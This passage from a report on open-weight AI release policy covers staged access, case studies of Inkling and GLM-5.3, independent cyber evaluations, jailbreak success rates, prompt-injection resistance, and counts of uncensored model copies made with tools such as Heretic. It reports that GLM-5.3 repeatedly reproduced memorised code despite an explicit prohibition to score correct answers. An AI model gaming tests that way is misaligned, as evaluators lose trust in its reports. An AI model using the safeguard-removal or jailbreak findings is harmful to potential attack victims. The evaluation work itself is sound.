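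A fixed baseline accounts for risk that accumulates across releases, but it can be unfair to later developers. Under a total limit of 5%, the first developer in the example could use up more than half of the allowance, and the second would have to keep its equally safe model private. Someone would also have to track the total across the whole field, which no single developer can do. A workable compromise is for each developer to compare its model with both the best available open-weight model and a fixed level of danger, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

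### The Inkling assessment

Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on July 15 that the full weights were already on Hugging Face and that the weights of a lighter model, Inkling-Small, would follow after testing. The company published a fuller account of its reasoning on July 31, when both models were already out.

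Neither model was among the most capable, so Thinking Machines mainly wanted to know whether the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It considered a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous ability "important but not sufficient". A model no more capable than its rivals may still be easier to misuse, so the company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its customisability, or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use.

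This extra condition matters when, for example, two models give equally good help with an attack, but one needs a $200,000 machine and the other runs on a laptop. Comparing their test scores would put the laptop model's marginal risk at zero, even though it could give the same help to many more people. Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, is too large for cheap hardware. The more plausible concern was its ability to take in pictures and speech, because someone who struggles to describe a technical problem in writing could show it to the model instead.

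The company's own tests of the Inkling models had three parts. The first covered CBRN and offensive hacking, and measured both the models' knowledge and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second covered a broad range of harmful requests, including tool-use tasks. The third paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The models' results were in line with those of other open-weight models in all three parts.

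Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release:

| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | Breaches of the company's rules for the model's behaviour |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous abilities in CBRN and hacking |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

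FAR.AI's work is most relevant to marginal risk from misuse. The tests of rule-breaking and of conversations with vulnerable people are valuable to businesses that use Inkling as published, but they provide little evidence about retrained copies.

The company published only a conclusion from the fine-tuning study, the last part of the assessment. The three safety scores on the Thinking Machines model card measure how a model responds with its refusals in place. On the adversarial part of one of these tests, FORTRESS, Inkling scored 78.0%, the best of six open-weight models, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0%. This difference hardly matters for marginal risk, because a person who wanted a compliant model could already download DeepSeek's.

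The assessment rightly covered worst-case modification, brought in outside testers and looked beyond raw ability. Inkling also trailed GLM-5.2 on most of the coding and reasoning tests in its model card, which makes it plausible that the release added little. But outsiders cannot verify the most important result, which came from the fine-tuning study.

### Opening access in stages

In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step and uses what it learns at each step to decide whether to continue. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size in 2019, publishing four versions from smallest to largest between February and November. Newer plans keep the model the same and change what people can do with it:

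1. **Hosted access:** people use the model through an app or API, with the developer's filters in place.
2. **Vetted partners:** selected organisations, such as security companies, get access to abilities that the developer restricts for everyone else.
3. **Hosted fine-tuning:** customers train their own versions, while the weights stay on the developer's servers.
4. **Weights:** anyone can download the model and change it.

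The order can vary. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners without offering it to the public. In each of the first three stages, the developer can still reverse its decision. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a convenient interface for hosted access also helps malicious people with poor technical skills. Some of them would never manage to run the weights themselves, so hosted access may be the stage that matters most for them.

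Each stage produces different evidence. Hosted access reveals jailbreaks and uses that the developer did not expect. Partners can show what skilled people achieve with the model on real work, which benchmarks measure poorly. Hosted fine-tuning most resembles publishing the weights, because customers modify the model. The developer can inspect customers' training data, test the resulting versions and see whether dangerous abilities appear by accident. It still cannot see what a malicious customer would do with no one watching, so it also needs its own tampering evaluation.

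A quiet trial proves less than it may seem to. Suppose a developer offers a model to 10,000 people and detects no serious misuse. The highest rate of misuse, p, that fits this result at 95% confidence comes from

(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.0003, or 3 people in 10,000. If a million people then download the weights, that rate would mean 300 misusers. The calculation also assumes that monitoring catches every case and that later users resemble the early ones. Probably they do not. Someone planning an attack has good reason to avoid a monitored service and wait for the download, especially if the developer has announced a date for it.

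Thinking Machines says that defenders need capable models to build defences, but that widening access for them also widens the group that could misuse the model. Its approach is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, and to move fast enough that what defenders learn is still useful. It adds that a model too risky to publish today may become less risky as defences improve. Less reassuringly, a model's marginal risk can also fall because another developer has published something just as dangerous.

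The company applied this approach to its next model in November 2026. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced that customers could use and fine-tune the model on Tinker, the company's hosted training service, while the weights stayed closed. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety testing and red teaming were complete. A week is enough to finish tests already under way and catch an obvious mistake, but too short to learn much from how customers use the model. Announcing the release week before the testers had finished also puts pressure on everyone involved to keep to it.

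### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is a harder test of staging than Inkling, because the model was clearly better at hacking than earlier open-weight models. Z.ai announced it on August 14, 2026, but withheld the weights until August 28. The company had trained the model to find software flaws, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that its skill at exploiting them grew beyond what the company had intended. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* reports 105 completed tasks in a two-hour test of exploit development, up from 29 for GLM-5.2.

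Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. OpenAI had done so in the United States a year earlier, when it postponed its open-weight model.

Z.ai said it would use the two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. Selected launch partners would get access first, and only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* describes the partners as security organisations working in controlled environments. Ordinary customers could also use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's subscriptions and API before the weights came out. Neither Axios nor Baptista and Chen name the partners, list the tests or mention a result that would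 have led Z.ai to cancel the release.

Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of the training would be included in the released weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify or use the model after publication.

Two weeks of testing could show whether the hosted safeguards worked, and partners might have found abilities that Z.ai had missed. If they had the weights or a version without refusals, they could also have estimated the worst case, though no public account reports that they did. The delay could not show that a modified copy would be safe, or reveal much about misuse, since attackers lost little by waiting two weeks for a copy that nobody could monitor.

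The delay may have helped more by giving defenders a head start. Z.ai launched a programme called Open Source Shield to check selected open-source projects for flaws and give their maintainers access to its models. It also said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. Fixing some of these before the weights were released would have reduced what attackers could do with the model. But two weeks gave developers little time to write fixes and users little time to install them, and anyone with the model could still search for flaws that nobody had found.

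Holding back a single model also left others in the family available. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, published a smaller version before the main one. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported on August 27 that the company had tested this smaller model anonymously under another name. A smaller model may be much worse at writing exploits, in which case publishing it early did no harm. The developer should check this separately for each version, since the results for one may not apply to another.

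The licence for GLM-5.3, as Zixuan Li of Z.ai described it, adds another condition for organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion, which must undergo a safety review if they want to offer the model to outside customers. It otherwise allows people to run, fine-tune and sell services based on the model. The review could improve safeguards at the largest hosting companies, which serve many people, but it does nothing about a criminal group with its own hardware. Licences are also hard to enforce, as Meta found when its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes that its terms prohibited.

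Not everyone thought the delay was enough. On August 17, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch of GLM-5.3. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this view because it sells competing closed models. Still, the model was far ahead of Kimi K3 at exploitation on Z.ai's own figures, and two weeks of testing did not reduce that lead.

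### Tiers that may never lead to open weights

Thinking Machines and Z.ai treated restricted access as a step toward publishing. The Centre for Future Generations proposes that some models stay restricted. Its *Beyond the binary*, written in July 2025 and posted more widely in February 2026, would make openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open. If a model exceeded a defined danger threshold but was valuable to science, only credentialed researchers could download it, under security rules. Others could run experiments on it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

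The main difference from the company plans is that the Centre for Future Generations wants government AI institutes to set the conditions for release. The institutes would develop the thresholds and testing methods with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument linking a specific safety claim to the evidence for it. With common thresholds, a company could not release a model simply because its internal standard was looser than a competitor's. In Transformer, the think tank's researchers add that the decision should take current circumstances into account, so a model that is unacceptable now might become acceptable after defences improve.

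Setting the thresholds is most of the difficulty, and the proposal leaves it to later work. It illustrates the problem with two reports on biological risk. The US National Academies of Sciences concentrated on specialised biological design tools, while RAND, a research organisation, examined general language models. Both thought current systems still required considerable expertise, but RAND treated the danger as much more urgent. A single threshold for "biological risk" would therefore hide disagreements about which tools matter and how soon.

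Restricted downloads carry a risk of leaks that sandboxes avoid, and a single leaked copy of a model's weights is enough to make the model public for good. The think tank compares restricted downloads to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which check researchers before letting them use sensitive data. But when Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, someone posted the weights online within about two weeks. A developer choosing this tier should accept that everyone may eventually have the model. For the most dangerous models, a sandbox or hosted access is safer, though this rules out research that needs the weights themselves.

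Restricting access can also be unfair. The think tank accepts that a strict policy could leave most of the world without the most capable models. Researchers at small or little-known institutions may find it harder to prove that they deserve access, even when their work is harmless.

### Evidence that should stop a release

A stage only protects people if some result could prevent the next one. The developer should write down those results before testing begins, because a company that has announced a launch will be tempted to explain away bad news. The evidence worth stopping for changes as the developer gives up control:

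| Before opening | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|
| Hosted access | Testers can reliably get seriously dangerous help past the safeguards, or the developer cannot detect misuse and cut it off |
| Access for vetted partners | The developer cannot verify the partners or secure the less restricted version they would use |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Harmful training data gets past the checks, or cheap training brings out a dangerous ability and the developer cannot contain the resulting version |
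| Weights | A modified copy gives substantially more help with severe harm than existing open-weight models, the total risk passes a fixed limit, or the worst-case tests are unfinished |

Uncertainty should count for more at later stages of release. Suppose the best estimate is that a model adds 3% to a risk, the acceptable limit is 5%, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to 10%. Offering the model through a monitored service may be reasonable, since the developer can learn more and withdraw it if the estimate is wrong. Publishing the weights on the same evidence would be an irreversible gamble, so an inconclusive test for a severe danger is a reason to delay their release.

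A result that stops one stage of release doesn't have to end all access. If hosted fine-tuning produces a dangerous version, the developer can switch off fine-tuning and keep the ordinary service running. If a tampering evaluation shows that the modified model is much better at hacking than anything already available, vetted defenders can keep using it while software makers repair the flaws it finds. The developer can then repeat the comparison against both the original baseline and the new one.

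By these standards, Inkling could pass the last row if the unpublished results are as good as Thinking Machines says. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai would have needed a strong argument that publishing the weights helped defenders enough to outweigh the added danger. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced tools, without depending on a few closed providers. Hosted access could have given many of them those tools while the weights stayed private. It would not have suited defenders who cannot send sensitive data to an outside company, or those whose provider blocks legitimate security work, as happened to Hugging Face. A developer in Z.ai's place would need to supply evidence of how many defenders are in either position and how much harm they could prevent.

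## Independent evaluation of models already released

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can test the model without asking permission. The results come too late to stop the release, but they help defenders learn what attackers may now be able to do, and they provide a check on the developer's claims. In 2026, government institutes in the United States, Britain, and Japan tested leading Chinese open-weight models. So did the nonprofit SaferAI, the security research firm Irregular, and Anthropic, which competes with the models' developers.

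### Choosing a copy and a host

Evaluators first have to decide exactly what to test. Companies that host the same weights may compress them differently, add filters or change the default settings, and each of these can alter a score. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, avoided this problem by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own cloud servers. It used the FP8 version, which stores each of the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. Compression can make a model worse, so CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two tests, one of science questions and one of competition mathematics.

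Testing a self-hosted copy shows what any private user, including an attacker, would have. The results are a poor guide to Z.ai's own service, which may behave differently, especially in tests of safeguards.

Evaluators have less choice of tests before a model's weights are released. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published their joint assessment on July 23, which gave defenders four days' notice. Because of Kimi K3's hosting set-up, the two institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests. Their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability came from a single benchmark, so it had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

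### How much effort to put in

Four of the assessments used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. Software runs the exploit and awards up to 16 points. The lowest levels are reaching the flawed code or crashing the program, and the highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target.

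CAISI allowed 300 messages per ExploitBench task. In other tests that required a model to work through many steps, it limited the number of tokens, weighted roughly by how much work they represent:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

CAISI set a limit of 1 million weighted tokens for its capture-the-flag test. A model would reach that limit, for example, by writing 500,000 tokens and processing 13.5 million input tokens, counting repeats, of which 1 million were new.

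Limiting tokens in an evaluation can understate what an attacker with a fixed budget could do. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, found that GLM-5.3 needed an average of 11.32 million tokens to reach ExploitBench's first level, more than GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. But reaching that level cost about $3.70 with GLM-5.3 and $7.26 with Opus 4.8, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

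The Japanese institute also came close to badly underestimating GLM-5.3. In its first run, the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so it scored zero on those tasks regardless of what it had written. The logs also contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4% of exchanges.

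The institute then changed three settings in its harness. It sent the model's earlier reasoning back with each new message, kept newly received reasoning in the context, and explicitly switched on the reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, almost 14 times the first result, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. Because it changed all three at once, the institute could not tell which had raised the averages.

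The first result looked suspicious because the new model scored so much lower than the old one. If GLM-5.3 had scored 3 points instead of 0.61, the institute might have published the figure without checking the logs. CAISI saw a smaller effect in mathematics, where GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

The number of attempts also has to match before anyone can compare two scores. The Japanese institute generally gave each model one attempt per task. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 three and counted the best. If a model has a 30% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in three is

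1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

or about 66%. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 was about 9.8 points, higher than the Japanese 8.34, and the extra attempts could account for the difference.

### Comparing with closed models

Closed models' safeguards can interfere with comparisons to open-weight models. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. But Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

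CAISI could measure more because it had versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without system-level safeguards, the filters that a company runs around its model. These versions still had their trained refusals. Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to get such versions, so government institutes can make comparisons that a nonprofit with an ordinary account cannot.

To combine results from many tests, CAISI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and estimates both from the results. The probability that the model completes the task is

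pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI's charts scale ability so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points above that level has a 91% chance.

This method rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. UK AISI had found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on narrow hacking tasks than on simulated networks. A single ability score cannot show this unevenness, because the method assumes that a model that is better at one task is better at all of them.

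### Scoring ability and safeguards separately

CAISI tested ability and safeguards separately, because a refusal in an ability test looks like incompetence, and an incompetent answer in a safeguards test can look like successful misuse. It wanted as few refusals as possible in the ability tests. In the safeguards tests, it used the closed models with the filters that the public encounters and the open-weight models without added filters, as someone hosting them privately would.

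GLM-5.2 behaved very differently in CAISI's two cyber safeguards tests. In the first, CAISI gave the model 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. It refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 publicly available jailbreaks. In the second, CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, and it never refused. The tasks stated no criminal purpose, and security researchers also write exploits for known flaws as part of their ordinary work. An attacker could probably get the same help by not mentioning the purpose.

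CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, because a model can comply with a request without giving a useful answer. The best jailbreak for the malicious cyber requests tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

GLM-5.2 looks worse in SaferAI's evaluation, where it refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. The two evaluations agree if SaferAI's cyber tasks resembled ExploitBench more than openly malicious requests. On biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested, but much more often than the American ones.

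Later open-weight models did no better. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the joint test. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a set of offensive cyber scenarios and recorded no refusals. According to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against the safeguarded Claude models in the same tests.

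Closed models are not all hard to misuse either. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of them, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both developers can still fix these weaknesses.

CAISI treats its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse open-weight models, since it used only prompts and did not test copies with the refusals removed. The results are most informative about casual misusers, who don't modify the model.

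In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it will carry them out. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. Against an automated search for new attacks, it resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. A business that runs GLM-5.2 wants this protection to work and has no reason to remove it, though its own fine-tuning might weaken it by accident.

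### What the assessments found

| Evaluator, 2026 | Model | Test | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench; capture-the-flag | 21.4%; 39.3% | Refused most openly malicious requests, but no exploit tasks |
| UK AISI / CAISI, July | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench; "The Last Ones" | 32%; step 17 of 32 on average | Did not prevent attempted attacks |
| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber and biology tasks | A few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | No refusals |
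| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench, best of three attempts | About 61% | – |
| Fasano and colleagues, September | GLM-5.3 | Building exploits | 50 of 410 attempts succeeded | Simple techniques worked 64–100% of the time |
| Irregular, October | GLM-5.3 | 13 multi-stage attacks | Completed 3 at least once | No refusals |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October | GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench, one attempt | 52% | – |

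The ExploitBench results agree well on the order of the models. For GLM-5.2, CAISI measured 21.4% on its own and 24% in a joint test with UK AISI, while the Japanese institute measured 21% after correcting its settings. For GLM-5.3, the outside scores were 52% and about 61%, compared with the 54.4% that Z.ai had published. The lowest corrected score for GLM-5.3 is 28 points above the highest outside score for GLM-5.2, so the improvement is much too large to come from differences in testing.

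The severity of the exploits also changed. In July, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe level. In the Japanese institute's tests, GLM-5.3 achieved it on 7 of the 41 tasks and took control of the program's next instruction on an eighth. GLM-5.2 did neither on any task, and Opus 4.8 achieved arbitrary code execution once.

Results from other kinds of test are less consistent. Although Kimi K3 could not build the most serious exploits, it completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network, in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. The network was built with a route for an attacker and has no defenders, so a model can succeed by persistently exploiting known weaknesses, whereas ExploitBench requires a model to defeat one well-maintained piece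 of software.

GLM-5.3 did better than any other open-weight model in Irregular's tests, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that it still trailed the leading models. The scenarios drew on real incidents and required the model to plan an attack, recover from failures and move between machines. In the three it completed, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, automated remote desktop sessions, and wrote and repaired its own tools for extracting data. The first closed model in which Irregular saw this kind of progress was GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

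GLM-5.3 is thus close to older frontier models at building exploits from known flaws, but further behind at carrying out a whole attack. For organisations that install patches late, the ability to build exploits matters most.

### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits if customers and governments regard GLM-5.3 as dangerous. Its researchers also chose the tasks, the techniques for getting past safeguards and the comparison model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. By Z.ai's own figures, the newer Mythos 5 was well ahead of GLM-5.3 at building exploits. Mythos Preview is the right comparison for judging whether the abilities Anthropic withheld in April are now available to everyone, but not for judging whether open-weight models have caught up with the best closed ones.

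The Donweb blog's article *GLM-5.3*, from October 2026, gives the main numbers. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. Treating the attempts as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. The difference of 1.5 points is smaller than that, so the test does not show that either model is better. The true uncertainty is larger if the 410 attempts include repeated tries at the same flaws, because some flaws are simply easier than others.

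Testers whose interests differ from Anthropic's reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.3's ability. On September 17, twelve days before Anthropic published, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI's ExploitBench score of about 61% for GLM-5.3 is close to the 57.2% it measured for Mythos Preview in July, although the July report does not mention taking the best of three attempts. Z.ai, which would gain from an exaggerated score but not from looking reckless, reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3.

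CAISI is not neutral either, since the US government wants American companies to lead in AI. But its report on GLM-5.2 included findings that favour Z.ai, such as the model's resistance to hijacking. The Japanese institute is probably the best check. On October 2, based on tests of GLM-5.2, it reported that the ability to build advanced exploits had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. It reversed that judgment four weeks later, after testing GLM-5.3 in the same way.

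There is less support for Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase what attackers can do. Irregular's tests confirm that the safeguards are weak, but attackers could have removed even the strictest refusals. Most of the increase comes from the release of the weights, and the weak safeguards also save attackers from having to look for a modified copy. Anthropic's comparison with Claude accurately describes what a person typing requests would experience, but it compares a model on its own with one that has a company's protections around it.

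Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders. None of these tests measures how many attackers or defenders use those abilities.

### Memorised answers and public tests

A test of finding software flaws can overstate a model's ability if the model remembers the original code. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had inserted into open-source programs. It reviewed transcripts of successful runs with the help of an AI agent and found that code GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of those runs. A model that remembers the original program can look for what has changed, but someone searching real software for unknown flaws has no clean original to compare it with. Cutting off internet access does not help, because the model learned the code in training.

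In a separate test, the researchers explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from writing out code from memory. It repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular considers this reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by breaking a rule that the test depends on. An evaluator who looked only at the answers would have recorded a success. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on memorised code. It advises operators to monitor a model's reasoning and actions as well as its results.

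This cheating happened in the tests of finding flaws and following instructions, and does not directly cast doubt on the three attacks that GLM-5.3 completed in simulated networks.

ExploitBench may have a similar weakness. All its flaws are public, and GLM-5.3's training data may have included analyses, patches or working exploits for them. The Japanese institute says its results cannot show whether the model reproduced a solution from its training data or worked one out. The results also do not establish which flaw an exploit used, because the grader checks only what the exploit achieves. But a criminal attacking computers that lack a two-year-old patch gains just as much from a memorized exploit as from a new one, so the benchmark is weak evidence only about flaws that nobody has published.

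Tests can also use material too recent for the model to have seen. Epoch AI's experiment with six Firefox releases, described by Lee, came closer to this because it used security fixes that had not yet reached users. Evaluators should still check whether each fix came after the model's training ended.

Private tests are another protection, and they can change the ranking. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75.3% and GPT-5.5 at 81.0%. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs into other languages, the scores were 41.7% and 78.0%. The gap grew from 6 points to 36, perhaps because Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 towards the public test or because the test appeared in its training data. But the benchmarks also measure different skills, which could widen the gap too. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and lost to it by 17 on the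 private one, and there is no particular reason to suspect that Opus memorised answers.

Developers can shape the impression a model makes by choosing which test to emphasise. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming known flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen. But GLM-5.3 was more than 23 points behind Mythos 5 on ExploitBench.

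ExploitBench results cover only part of an attack on a browser. The benchmark runs V8 by itself, while a real browser has other protections, including a sandbox that limits what an exploit can do. An attacker who controls V8 still has to escape the sandbox to take over the computer.

### Little testing of biology

Every assessment of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in the table concerns hacking. SaferAI's assessment of GLM-5.2 also included dual-use biology tasks. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how often and how fully the model answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were right. A model that gives detailed but wrong instructions would therefore look as dangerous on this test as one that gives correct ones.

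General science tests fill little of this gap. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, which includes graduate-level biology questions, and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. These scores show a lot of scientific knowledge, but the test does not cover the practical laboratory skills that OpenAI's researchers thought most likely to hold an attacker back.

Hacking skill is easier to test than skill with laboratory protocols because a computer can run an exploit and check immediately whether it works. The Japanese institute's full run of GLM-5.3 took about 74 hours and needed no human grading. A specialist has to judge a laboratory protocol, and safely confirming that it works requires a harmless substitute experiment. Publishing the test questions could help someone plan an attack, so outside groups often cannot share or reuse each other's tests.

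Outside evaluators could test released models more thoroughly than they have. A government institute with biology specialists could put the same private questions to an open-weight model with its refusals removed and to a closed model that has already been assessed, then have experts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss included most of these steps. Until someone does this for the newest open-weight models, CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 is evidence that the model will answer, but not of how useful its answers would be.

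### Testing the whole population

An attacker can choose any available model, and the best choice keeps changing. In 2026 the strongest open-weight model for hacking was GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July, GLM-5.3 in August and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after its release, and published it on July 17, ten days before the weights of a stronger model were due. When the Japanese institute reported on October 2 that advanced exploit-building had spread only to a limited extent, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for five weeks. The institute published its corrected view five days before Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro.

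Testing only the model that leads on general benchmarks could miss the most dangerous one. Kimi K3 was much weaker at building exploits than its general scores suggested, and another model could be much stronger. Evaluators also need to retest older models. The Japanese institute found abilities in GLM-5.3 that its first run had missed after making three changes to its test settings, and a better harness next year could reveal dangerous abilities in a model that looks harmless now.

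Computing costs need not prevent independent evaluation. The Japanese institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 ExploitBench tasks cost $679. At that price, testing ten models every month would cost about $80,000 a year. Simulated networks cost more to build and run, as do private tasks that replace leaked ones. Somebody also has to read the logs to find out why a model failed.

Government institutes are the obvious candidates to do the core of this work. They can get closed models without filters, keep sensitive tests private, and warn the organisations at risk. Their joint test of Kimi K3 shows that they can also publish results within a week of a launch, if the developer offers the model as a service first. Their weakness is that a government may want a foreign competitor's model to look bad, or a domestic one to look good. Such bias would be easier to detect if institutes in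 several countries ran the same tests with the same settings.

Nonprofits and security firms can try methods the institutes have not thought of. Irregular found the memorised code by asking how GLM-5.3 reached its answers, which a benchmark score does not show. Universities can build the tests, as Carnegie Mellon did with ExploitBench. Developers such as Anthropic have the money and expertise to test rivals' models thoroughly, and should publish enough detail for someone without a competing product to repeat the work. At a minimum, every evaluator should report which copy of the model it used, where that copy ran, the settings, the number of attempts and the budget, because differences in these explain much of the disagreement between scores for the same weights.

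## Monitoring modified copies and real-world misuse

Evaluators usually test the version of a model that its developer published, but an attacker can choose from thousands of modified copies. Nobody keeps a complete record of these copies or of what people do with them. Hosting sites can count uploads and downloads, cloud companies can monitor their own servers, and security firms can examine break-ins. None of them can see what happens on a private computer unless it leaves traces somewhere else.

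### Counting copies without safeguards

A derivative model is a modified copy of a released model, usually published by someone other than the original developer. Many are made for ordinary purposes. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, found that fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads, models with further pretraining for 16%, and compressed models for 4%. Some models had been modified two or more times, so a downloaded copy may be several modifications removed from the version that evaluators tested.

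10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count of model copies with their safeguards removed. The researchers searched Hugging Face for telltale terms in English, Chinese and Japanese, collected everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. They found 3,471 original uncensored models from between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 copies that other people had repackaged, mostly by compressing them to run on ordinary computers.

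The people who remove safeguards from models are different from those who repackage them. At least 1,055 accounts removed safeguards, and 61% of these published only one modified model. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the repackaged copies. The largest of the three runs a partly automated service that takes requests from the public.

Removing a model's safeguards used to require some knowledge of how the model works internally. In November 2025, a free tool called Heretic made it possible with a single command. The average number of new uncensored models per month rose from about 89 before Heretic's release to about 338 afterwards.

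10a Labs did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgment, so nobody knows how many models it misclassified. The search also left out private copies and other hosting sites, such as China's ModelScope. Searching by name misses uncensored models whose names don't identify them as uncensored. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) instead linked models to their training datasets. If someone had deliberately removed refusals from a dataset, a model trained on it was probably uncensored, whatever its name. According to 10a Labs, that study identified about 11,000 uncensored models.

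Simpler counts rely on the labels that uploaders choose. The radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* reported 22 million downloads in 30 days across more than 6,000 self-labelled uncensored models, an average of at most about 3,700 per model. There may be far fewer users than downloads, because one person or server may download the same files repeatedly.

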